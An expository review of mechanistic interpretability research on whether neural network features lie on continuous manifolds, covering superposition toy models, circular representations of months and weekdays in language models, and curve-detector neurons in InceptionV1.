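# Do the features learned by neural networks form continuous manifolds?

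## What it means for features to form a manifold

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for the input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Activations at a given layer all have the same length, so each is a vector, or point, in a shared space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have mostly looked for features as separate directions in this space. A rival idea, or on some readings a more general one, is that many features belong to continuous families. On this view, dates, counts, colours or angles lie along curves and surfaces in activation space, called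 feature manifolds, and position on the manifold encodes the value.

This section's running example is the orientation of a curved edge in a small patch of an image. An arc can open in any direction, so its orientation is an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, with 359 next to 0. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each fire most for one orientation and less as the arc turns away from it. A plot of a unit's response against a variable such as orientation is called a tuning curve. These neurons' tuning curves are bumps that together cover the whole circle of orientations. Covering a manifold with many units that each respond to one stretch of it is called tiling.

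### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space, and length along a direction gives the strength of the feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this as a sum. If the features present have directions w₁, w₂ and so on, and strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation is

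x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

For example, "arc opening upwards" might have one direction and "fur" another. The activation for a furry patch with a strong upward arc would then be a large multiple of the arc direction plus some multiple of the fur direction. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the activation vector x is often the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output.

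A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that a network can represent more than d features if their directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also affects readings along directions that overlap with its own. Interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs.

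Researchers use a few tools to look for features. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that they train to read a property from activations, such as the angle of the arc. Steering means changing the activations during a run to see how the network's behaviour changes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotting the top two or three lets researchers view a high-dimensional cloud. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. A dictionary feature is one of these directions together with its strength, which varies from one activation to the next.

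The success of these linear tools is the main evidence that features are directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes this success as support for a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions, and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation, not a law. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples to the strong version, that all features are directions, including circular representations of weekdays and months. The weak version needs only one feature to be a direction, so it is hard to falsify, as they also point out.

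### Features on a curve

The question in its present form goes back to a short note by Chris Olah and Josh Batson in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Work on superposition had assumed discrete features. Olah and Batson observed that in practice features may lie on a manifold, "where nearby features respond to similar data", and gave the orientation of curves as an example. A vision network could in principle represent a curve's angle with one neuron, or with two neurons for its sine and cosine. InceptionV1 instead has about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. Olah and Batson asked why a network would split up a continuous property this way, and used a toy network to investigate.

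*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) later gave a definition. It treats a concept as the space of its possible values and considers a continuous map that sends different values to different points in activation space. The manifold is the set of points the map reaches. If the values form an interval, the manifold is a curve; if a circle, a loop; and if a rectangle, a sheet. Any of these may bend and twist through activation space.

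Because a manifold can bend, we count its dimensions in two ways. Suppose the network places an arc of angle θ at the point (cos θ, sin θ) in some plane. The resulting circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number locates each point on it, and an extrinsic dimension of 2, because it spans two dimensions of activation space. The gap can be wider, as Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters so far in a line of text along a curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variation.

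*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests why a one-dimensional concept might occupy so many dimensions. Layers act on each other's outputs largely through linear operations, and a curve that winds through more dimensions allows those operations to compute more functions of the concept's value. The orientation circle is an example. The closeness of two activations can be measured by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On the plain circle, two arcs 60 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.5, so a linear reading of one also responds substantially to the other. Adding two coordinates turns the point for θ into (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The set is still a loop of intrinsic dimension 1, but arcs 60 degrees apart now have a similarity of exactly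 0. Past 60 degrees the similarity becomes negative, reaches about −0.56 near 104 degrees, and rises back to 0 for arcs that face opposite ways. This fall below zero and later rise is called ringing, and it also occurs in real networks.

An arc also has a strength, since it may be crisp or barely visible. In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that the usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and a feature grows more intense by scaling. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper, and it allows manifolds but limits their geometry. If intensity is scaling, each point on the manifold lies on a ray from the origin and moves along that ray toward zero as the feature fades, so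 a change in meaning must change the direction of the vector, not its length.

A discrete feature is a single ray, and a one-dimensional feature manifold is a curve together with all its scalings, something like a cone with its tip at the origin. The intrinsic dimension of 1 counts position along the curve but not strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles for weekdays and months in which intensity appeared as the radius, and concluded that a cone was the better description.

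Olah's account also explains why the older evidence for directions does not settle whether features form manifolds. At a single orientation, such as 30 degrees, the cone reduces to one ray with one meaning, so a probe for arcs at 30 degrees will work along that ray whether or not neighbouring rays fill in the rest of the cone. Even a probe for the value itself can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the character count almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect) from activations that do not lie along a single line.

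### Activations as sums of manifolds

An input has many properties at once, so a full account must say how manifolds combine. The usual proposal, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call an additive mixture of manifolds, is that they add:

x = Σ mᵢ, with one point mᵢ from each manifold Mᵢ in S

Here S is the small set of manifolds, out of many, that are active for this input. Modell and colleagues write strength and position separately, so each term becomes mᵢ = ρᵢφᵢ(zᵢ), where ρᵢ is the strength, zᵢ is the value of the concept, and φᵢ(zᵢ) is the unit vector that represents that value.

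A toy activation space could have three dimensions, with the orientation circle in the first two and a "fur" direction along the third. A strong arc at 90 degrees on a slightly furry patch then gives the activation 2·(0, 1, 0) + 0.5·(0, 0, 1) = (0, 2, 0.5). If the arc rotates to 0 degrees, the activation moves around a circle to (2, 0, 0.5). If the arc then fades out, the activation moves to (0, 0, 0.5).

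Fur in this example has a strength but no value, so its φ is constant. If the same holds for every feature, each φᵢ(zᵢ) is a fixed direction wᵢ, each manifold is a ray, and the sum becomes ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + …, which is the formula of Elhage and colleagues. The linear representation hypothesis is thus the special case in which every manifold is a ray. (Bhalla and colleagues require their manifolds to be bounded, so strictly they recover finite stretches of rays, but this makes no difference for real activations.) The general formula adds a second unknown, which is where on each manifold the activation lies. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which adopts the formula, separates this question from that of which factors are present. Neither paper claims that real networks obey the formula exactly.

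Features can form manifolds and still be in superposition. If manifold i spans kᵢ dimensions and the kᵢ add up to more than d, the manifolds cannot all be at right angles to one another and must overlap. This would happen in a network with 1,000 dimensions and 500 manifolds of extrinsic dimension 4, which would need 2,000 dimensions to avoid overlap. According to Engels and colleagues, interference stays low when any unit vector from one feature's subspace has at most a small dot product with any unit vector from another's. Within a single manifold, however, neighbouring points are nearly parallel, as Olah stressed, and that overlap encodes the closeness of values such as 30 and 35 degrees.

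One-dimensional features can also produce curves. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that all features are one-dimensional, and that a small set of them, active in the right combinations, should reproduce the curved shapes in the manifold examples. Olah had conceded in 2024 that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but he thought the manifold description was more natural where there is continuity, which can be tested.

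### Three claims that can come apart

"Orientation forms a manifold" can mean at least three things. The neighbour claim is that features are arranged so that neighbours respond to similar inputs, with the feature for 30 degrees nearer to the one for 40 than to the one for 90. The continuity claim is that activations fill out a continuous set, so that 33.7 degrees has its own place between 33 and 34. The use claim is that the network computes with an activation's position on that set, so that moving the activation along the set would predictably change what the network does. People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another.

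Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, but not continuously. The activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, and those for the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure, with nothing in between. Seven clusters in the right order are enough to show that neighbouring days have neighbouring representations, but not that the representations form a continuous circle. Formal definitions do not help much here. Modell and colleagues hypothesise a continuous one-to-one match between values and directions, and a concept with only seven values meets that condition trivially.

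Olah proposed testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B, with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The late version of each day shifted towards the next day, and the early version towards the day before. This is only modest evidence for continuity, because two extra positions per day, on a plot of two principal components, do not fill a circle, and a simple blend of a Monday direction and a Tuesday direction would also land between the two.

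Researchers can just as easily find an ordered arrangement without showing that the model uses it. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 sentences that state the year in which something began and break off partway through the year in which it ended. GPT-2 correctly favours later years. PCA showed the starting years in order in the input to the layers that make the comparison, but removing the dimensions PCA had found hardly changed performance. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the output of the attention heads, the components that carry it forward, lowered the model's margin in favour of correct years only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Information about the year may well survive in other forms, so this does not prove that the ordered arrangement is unused, but the PCA plot was no evidence that the model relied on it. Similarly,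 GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle, but when asked for the day "two days from Monday" and similar questions, it got only 8 of 49 right, against 31 for Mistral 7B.

Whether a network uses a representation also depends on the task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid, or to places along a line, and showed four open-weights language models long sequences in which neighbouring words followed one another. Distances between the activations came to match distances in the layout, although no word lay between two adjacent ones. The models reliably continued the sequence with a valid neighbour when it was in their own unfinished reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens before the answer, even though their activations reflected the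 layout about equally well. Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response there, and inert if it doesn't. A representation also doesn't have to be continuous to be used, since a network could do calendar arithmetic on seven separate points, one for each day of the week.

### Other uses of the word

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does. Bhalla and colleagues write in a footnote that the name is "partly convention" and "partly hope" in this field. They say researchers observe curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, but whether these meet the strict definition is an open problem.

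The better-known manifold hypothesis is about data. Natural images, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and the hypothesis is that they lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) extends the idea to all activations taken together. A feature manifold concerns only one concept, and a single activation is a sum of points from several feature manifolds. The cloud of all activations could have hundreds of intrinsic dimensions even if orientation contributed only one, and a cloud with few dimensions would not by itself show that any particular concept had its own curve.

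Research on classification uses "manifold" in a third sense. An object manifold is the set of all activations that one object produces as its position, size, lighting or viewpoint varies. Researchers typically ask how easily a flat boundary can separate the manifold for "dog" from the manifold for "cat". For this purpose, the classifier should ignore where an activation lies within the dog manifold, whereas an activation's location on a feature manifold is the value the network represents.

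## Toy models of features arranged on a circle

In a large network, nobody knows beforehand what the features are, so any finding about their arrangement depends on a guess about what to look for. Toy models remove the guess because researchers choose the features themselves. They generate data from those features, train a small network on the data, and inspect the direction the network uses for each feature.

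### Independent features form polytopes

Elhage and colleagues built the best-known toy model in 2022. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The network has a direction wᵢ for each feature in a space of d dimensions, with d smaller than n, and adds up the directions, weighted by the strengths aᵢ, to get the activation x. It then reads each strength back along the same direction:

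âᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is a learned constant called a bias, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training reduces the squared error between the input and output strengths.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the d most important features and dropping the rest. Superposition appears when the network has a ReLU and the features are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose the first feature points to +1 and the second to −1, so that x = a₁ − a₂. If only the first is active, x is positive, and the ReLU passes it on to the first readout and sets the second to zero. The scheme fails only when both features are active and cancel. If each feature is either on or off, and on 5% of the time, the scheme recovers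 about 95% of each feature's variance, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions and found that the features formed antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions), triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. Different shapes often occupied subspaces at right angles to one another. These shapes, called polytopes, resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out on a sphere. When only one feature is active, negative overlap adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero, but positive overlap does, so training pushes the directions apart.

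Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly an accident of their model. In Anthropic's May 2023 updates, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah added that clean shapes depend on the number of features per dimension and on how long training lasts. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of the shapes. It proves, under an assumption about the spectrum of the weights, that features must separate into groups and that each group forms a tight frame. A tight frame is a set of vectors that covers its subspace evenly, as the corners of a regular pentagon do.

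Independent features can form a pentagon, but their order around it is arbitrary. The order is meaningful only if some features are more closely related than others. Elhage and colleagues introduced such relationships by training a network on six features in three pairs, where the two members of a pair always activated together. When the features were rarely active, the network arranged them in a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became active more often, each pair gradually merged into a single direction, its principal component. They remark that it would be interesting to think about continuous families of features in this way, such as one feature in many rotations, but do not pursue the idea.

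### A circle of features

Olah and Batson pursued the idea in their May 2023 note. They kept the ReLU autoencoder but replaced the independent features with a large number of features at equal angles around a circle. To generate an input, they picked a random angle θ and a random magnitude m. The feature at angle φ then has the strength

a_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is within 90·ℓ degrees of θ, and 0 otherwise

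The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network must distinguish positions. For example, 12 features might be spaced 30 degrees apart, with θ = 0 and m = 1. If ℓ = 1, the feature at 0 degrees has strength 1, its two neighbours have 0.87, the next pair 0.5, and the pair at 90 degrees 0. If ℓ = 1/2, the feature at 0 degrees still has strength 1, but its neighbours have 0.5 and the next pair 0, so three features are active instead of five.

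At ℓ = 1, two dimensions are enough for a perfect solution. Each feature points in the direction of its own angle, with length 1/√3. For θ = 0, the five active features add up to a vector of length √3 that points towards 0 degrees. The dot product of this vector with the feature at angle φ is cos φ, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so the output matches all 12 strengths. The same holds for every other θ and m. At ℓ = 1/2, this arrangement fails. The dot product still falls off as the cosine of the angle, so the feature at 60 degrees comes out half as strong as the one at 0, when it should be zero. A negative bias could remove this excess at one magnitude but not at all of them, because the excess grows with m and the bias is fixed.

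Olah and Batson trained networks at different length scales and saw what they called "emergent discretization", in which a network represents a continuous family in discrete units. They speculated that this may be what researchers mean when they talk about features. It would also help explain InceptionV1's family of curve neurons. But they described the results as extremely preliminary, and they saw hints that the discreteness at the smallest length scale was an optimisation failure, meaning that training had settled on a worse solution than the best available. This is plausible, because Elhage and colleagues had to train their own two-dimensional models several times and keep the run with the lowest error to get clean shapes.

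Even if the features really are discrete, the activations could still be continuous. With ℓ = 1/2 and θ = 15 degrees, the features at 0 and 30 degrees both have strength 0.87, and the activation lies halfway between their directions. As θ changes, the activation moves smoothly from one direction to the next, so a network with a dozen separate feature directions could still produce a continuous loop of activations.

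### Correlated words

Researchers were finding that related features cluster together in language models and that the days of the week form a circle, unlike the polytopes in earlier toy models. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that superposition alone does not explain such structure and recommended studying toy models more closely. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) attributed the difference to the data, because the earlier toy models used mostly independent features, unlike those of real text.

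They trained the same ReLU autoencoder on word lists from the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing common words such as prepositions. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appears in them and a 0 for each that doesn't. This gave about 1.6 million training examples. These inputs omit word order and grammar but keep the correlations between words in real text, and the researchers still know exactly what the features are. They call the setting Bag-of-Words Superposition, or BOWS.

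Their main finding is that interference can help. The two-dimensional solution for ℓ = 1 is already a counterexample to Olah's remark in May 2023 that interference between features "always seems harmful". The feature at 0 degrees reads back as 1, but it contributes only a third of that itself. The other two thirds come from the features at 30 and 60 degrees on either side, because their directions overlap with its own. If it were active alone, it would read back as 1/3, and its neighbours would wrongly read as slightly active. It is never active alone in this data, so the overlap does no harm. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They show that a linear autoencoder can rely on it completely, with no error, if the features' correlations have no more independent patterns than there are hidden dimensions.

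This solution also uses smaller weights overall. To recover features one at a time and filter out the interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about the number of features. In a linear autoencoder that projects onto the main patterns, they add up to only the number of hidden dimensions. For 12 features in two dimensions, that is 2 instead of 12. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution with the smaller total.

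Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition. Features are in linear superposition if their directions overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them to a chosen accuracy. They are in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can recover them to that accuracy, as with two rare, independent features that point in opposite directions.

Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 on-or-off features, in which features close together on a circle tend to be on at the same time, and trained autoencoders with different numbers of hidden dimensions on it. A linear autoencoder reproduced the circular pattern. A ReLU autoencoder did the same with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs instead, and with 12 it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the others. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which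 six antipodal pairs can be at right angles to one another. The statistics of the data stayed the same throughout, so the ReLU autoencoder's circle depended on having few hidden dimensions as well as on the correlations between features.

The months of the year behave similarly in the word data. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and PCA on the 12 month columns puts the months in order around a circle. In an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the learned directions for the months form the same circle, with "Christmas" on the winter side and "summer" on the summer side. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. Prieto and colleagues also found a circle of weekdays in a second collection of web text, and a circle of months in a small transformer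 trained to list the words it had seen so far.

The network can use both constructive interference and filtering for the same word. "Beatles" is too rare to get much space of its own, and the network hardly reconstructs it when it appears alone. In real passages, its R² rises above 0.5 because words that often appear with it add to the network's output for "Beatles". Context improves the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain the word. When the context appears without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal.

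Circles also appear and disappear at different numbers of hidden dimensions for different concepts. As Prieto and colleagues added hidden dimensions, the months moved towards right angles to one another and lost their order, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer in the text, kept theirs. Clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and distinct again at 800 with weight decay. Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still fell into sensible clusters, so a word's position among its neighbours can be right even when the network has stored little about the word itself.

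The month circle in BOWS is good evidence for the neighbour claim, and co-occurrence explains the order of the months. The circle does not support the continuity claim, because the inputs represent the months as 12 words that are each present or absent, and nothing in the data corresponds to a date between two months. Prieto and colleagues conclude that circles of this kind can arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features, so a circle does not by itself refute the linear representation hypothesis.

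### Presence-coding and value-coding

Co-occurrence cannot explain every circle, because networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face) arrange the numbers in circles even when every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as whether the current token is "cat", that a linear classifier can detect from the activation. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that a linear probe can recover from the activation.

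The two produce circles in different ways. A circle of presence-coding features consists of several directions, one for each month, and it forms only if the months are correlated and space is short. A circle of value-coding features needs just two numbers, the sine and the cosine, and appears when someone plots one against the other. It can exist in a network with no superposition at all. (The name invites confusion. Olah and Batson had borrowed the terms "value coding" and "variable coding" from neuroscience, where value coding usually means that different neurons respond to different values. The value-coding of Prieto and colleagues is closer to variable coding.)

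They tested the idea on two tasks. In the first, a small network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. In the second, it takes two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and outputs which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. Each pair appears only once in the data, so the inputs have no correlations to exploit. In the map task, a linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. In the addition task, the sines and cosines were linearly readable.

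Next they removed parts of the learned vectors for the numbers and cities. In one condition they kept only the subspace that carries the values and replaced everything else with its average, which affected more than 90% of the dimensions. In the other they removed only the value subspace.

| What remains | Accuracy, map | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
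| Everything except the value subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% on the map task and just under 1% on addition. Almost all of the ability therefore depends on a few dimensions, and those dimensions are nearly enough on their own. Unlike the month circle, this is evidence for the use claim. Deleting a subspace shows only that the network needs it. Stronger evidence would be that moving a city's vector 100 miles north changes the answers accordingly, which would show that the network uses position in the way the map suggests.

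Prieto and colleagues use this contrast to derive a test for real networks. A researcher who finds a circle or a line checks whether it matches the pattern in which the features occur together. If it does, as for the months, the shape probably reflects correlated features in superposition. If the shape appears where the inputs are uncorrelated, the network has probably learned the values because its task requires them. Prieto and colleagues use the term "feature manifold" only in the second case.

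The second half of the test is more convincing than the first, because a shape that forms from uncorrelated inputs cannot come from co-occurrence, while a shape that matches co-occurrence could still come from value-coding. Neighbouring months occur together in ordinary text, but calculating with months can also be useful to a model, for instance to find the date six weeks after another. Either cause would produce the same circle. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two in real models to future work, and they suggest that one representation could have both parts, such as a city with a direction for its identity and a component for its coordinates.

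Value-coding also fits poorly with the idea that scaling a feature makes it more intense. If a direction encodes the cosine of an angle, doubling the activation along it gives a different cosine, or an impossible one above 1, rather than a stronger version of the same angle. A circle can avoid this problem because scaling the sine and cosine together changes the radius but not the angle, as in Olah's cone. The problem remains for a map, at least if the two coordinates are all that the network stores, because doubling both of them gives a different place.

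### The distance to large models

Toy models can prove that something is possible. BOWS proves that a network can arrange features in a circle without representing any continuous quantity, and the map task proves that a network can learn a continuous layout from questions about direction alone. Neither proves that a given circle in a language model arose the same way. Toy models also can't show whether real features form continuous families, because their designers decide whether the toy features do when they create the data, as Olah and Batson did by constructing features that lie on a circle.

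The shapes also depend on details that differ between a toy model and a large one. Shi and colleagues point out that changing the training objective turns the small polytopes of the 2022 model into one large block of overlapping features, and that correlated data turns them into clusters and cycles. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but called their geometric results "much more uncertain". An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, while predicting text may require a language model to compare two dates or to count, and a layout that suits storage may not suit these computations.

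Prieto and colleagues describe BOWS as deliberately simple. It reads and writes features along the same directions, which real networks need not do, and they have no complete account of when constructive interference outweighs filtering. They propose using BOWS to test sparse autoencoders, since the results can be compared with the true geometry. To predict from BOWS whether the months form a circle in a particular language model, we would need to know how much capacity the model has for months, given everything else it represents, and nobody has a way to measure that.

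## Curve detectors and other evidence from vision networks

InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and household objects. It developed neurons that respond to curved edges, although it was not trained to find curves. These neurons are the oldest direct evidence for the neighbour claim in a network whose features no researcher had chosen.

### How researchers identified the curve neurons

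InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. *Curve Detectors* is mainly about ten of them in layer 3b. The researchers began with feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. This always produced curves, even when they also optimised for varied images.

Feature visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most. To see how one neuron behaves at ordinary activation levels, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without looking at the neuron's responses, into four groups: curves in its preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. Curves in the preferred orientation produced the strongest responses, while curves more than 45 degrees off produced the lowest values, measured before the ReLU.

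The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total output, and the researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. A closer look partly supported this explanation, because many of the images that activated the neuron despite being labelled as having no curve contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

The researchers also drew artificial curves so they could vary orientation and curvature exactly. Some of these simple drawings raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour and brightness had little effect.

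Finally, they rotated images to measure the tuning curves of all ten neurons. As one neuron's response falls, the next one's rises. The hand-sorted images suggest that each neuron responds to curves within about 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and two or three would respond to any given curve.

### Why ten neurons for one angle

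A sine and a cosine are enough to specify an angle, but a neuron with a ReLU cannot output a negative number. Encoding an angle this way would therefore take about four neurons, one each for the positive and negative parts of the sine and the cosine, whereas InceptionV1 uses ten.

Ten overlapping detectors can encode the angle just as exactly. Suppose they respond as the features did in the toy network that Olah and Batson built at Anthropic, with a length scale of ℓ = 1/2. A detector's response to an arc of strength m is m at its preferred orientation and falls along a cosine to 0 at 45 degrees away. An arc at 10 degrees then produces a response of 0.94m in the detector for 0 degrees, 0.62m in the detector for 36 degrees, and 0 in the others. An arc at 20 degrees produces 0.77m and 0.85m in the same two detectors, so their responses distinguish the two angles even though no detector prefers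 either one. A fainter arc lowers both responses by the same factor, so their ratio still gives the angle, and their size gives the strength.

The extra neurons probably let the next layer respond to a narrower range of orientations. Any weighted sum of a sine and a cosine is another wave of the same width, which is positive over half the circle. Such a sum cannot restrict a later neuron to arcs from a narrower range, which it might use to assemble a spiral or the rim of a cup. With separate detectors, the later neuron can have large weights on one or two of them and near-zero weights on the rest. This explanation is plausible, but it does not explain why there are ten detectors.

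### Equivariant families

If the image in the example rotates by 36 degrees, the arc at 10 degrees moves to 46 degrees. The responses of 0.94m and 0.62m now come from the neurons for 36 and 72 degrees, so the pattern is the same but shifted by one neuron. Researchers call a family of neurons equivariant if transforming the input shifts the response from one member to the next. The curve neurons are equivariant to rotation and largely invariant to colour, which means that changing the colour has little effect on their responses.

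Equivariance is stronger evidence of order than a plot that shows related features side by side, because the rotation determines which neuron comes next. A researcher can check this without choosing a projection or a measure of similarity. The design of InceptionV1 also doesn't guarantee equivariance to rotation. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it treats a shifted curve like the original. It has no such rule for rotation, so InceptionV1 had to learn each curve detector separately.

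The family of curve detectors takes shape over several layers. Many of the earlier curve neurons also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. These weak responses, which the researchers call echoes, are gone in layer 3b. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how the network builds these neurons by setting the weights of an artificial version by hand. The handmade neurons responded to curves of different sizes and orientations much as the trained ones do.

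The real curve detectors are less regular than the idealised family. Those in layer 3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. Tiny changes in the orientation or curvature of an artificial curve can also change a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so the responses vary smoothly only at a coarse scale.

### Filling the gaps

The network does represent some of the missing orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, including the part of 3b where the curve neurons are concentrated. She then showed the network artificial curves like those in the original study. Some of the autoencoders' features closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to missing orientations that no single neuron detected.

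Gorton also looked at a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When she trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the third came from a flaw in the method. Gorton described the work as a very early report that gives examples and does not test the pattern systematically. Even so, it shows that the number ten has no special status, because the network spreads some orientations over several neurons and the number of curve features a researcher finds depends on the method used.

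### The shape of the curve manifold

If the detectors tile a circle of orientations, their activations might simply form a flat circle, but Olah gave a reason to expect a more complicated shape in his July 2024 note for Anthropic. A network may need to tell neighbouring orientations apart better than a flat circle allows, and could do so by bending the circle into further dimensions. Olah warned that when a manifold looks clean in its first few principal components, the remaining components may look like noise but be essential to the geometry.

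Gorton examined the geometry of the curve features in a second study, *Curve Detector Manifolds in InceptionV1*. Gurnee and colleagues credit Olah with predicting that such manifolds would ripple, and Gorton with later observing the ripples in these features. A rippled circle weaves in and out of the plane, and in three dimensions it can look like the seam of a baseball.

*Structuring Sparsity* has since measured the shape. It uses block-sparse featurizers, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn small groups of directions, called blocks. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use any combination of its directions. One 16-dimensional block was active for curves of every orientation. The researchers rotated an artificial curve through the full circle, recorded the block's output, and split the resulting loop into harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle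 per rotation, the second completes two, and so on. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

Each harmonic needs two dimensions, so the three harmonics that make up 89% of the variance of a one-dimensional loop take up six dimensions. The higher harmonics are the ripples, and they separate nearby orientations. If each harmonic traces an even circle, their shares of the variance imply that, after subtracting the average activation, two arcs 60 degrees apart have a similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 on a flat circle.

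*Structuring Sparsity* presents the manifold as previously undiscovered, which is hard to reconcile with Gorton's earlier observation, although the measured harmonics are new. The interpretation of the harmonics is also open to question. Fel, Kowal and Byun's post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, calls them "symmetries the model has learned" and suggests that InceptionV1's neurons that respond alike to a curve and its opposite are reading out the second harmonic. But separate detectors with bump-shaped tuning curves produce harmonics automatically. For the idealised bumps above, the first three harmonics would account for about 45%, 31% and 16% of the variance. The measured shares differ from those of a random baseline, but so would the shares for any orderly set of bumps.

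The bumps and the harmonics are therefore two descriptions of the same loop. *Structuring Sparsity* argues that the many separate curve features in a sparse autoencoder are an artefact of the method. This argument is reasonable for dictionary features, whose number depends on the researcher's settings, but less convincing for the neurons, because they are parts of the network and the next layer receives their outputs separately.

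### Evidence from other vision networks

Orientation is easy to test because anyone can rotate an image, but researchers have also found other properties arranged in order. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes three paths that Carter and colleagues had found by hand through the activations of a later InceptionV1 layer. The number of fruit changed gradually along one path, the number of people along another, and the blurriness of foliage along the third. This is weak evidence for continuous manifolds, because similar images have similar activations in almost any network, and someone who looks for a gradual path will often find one.

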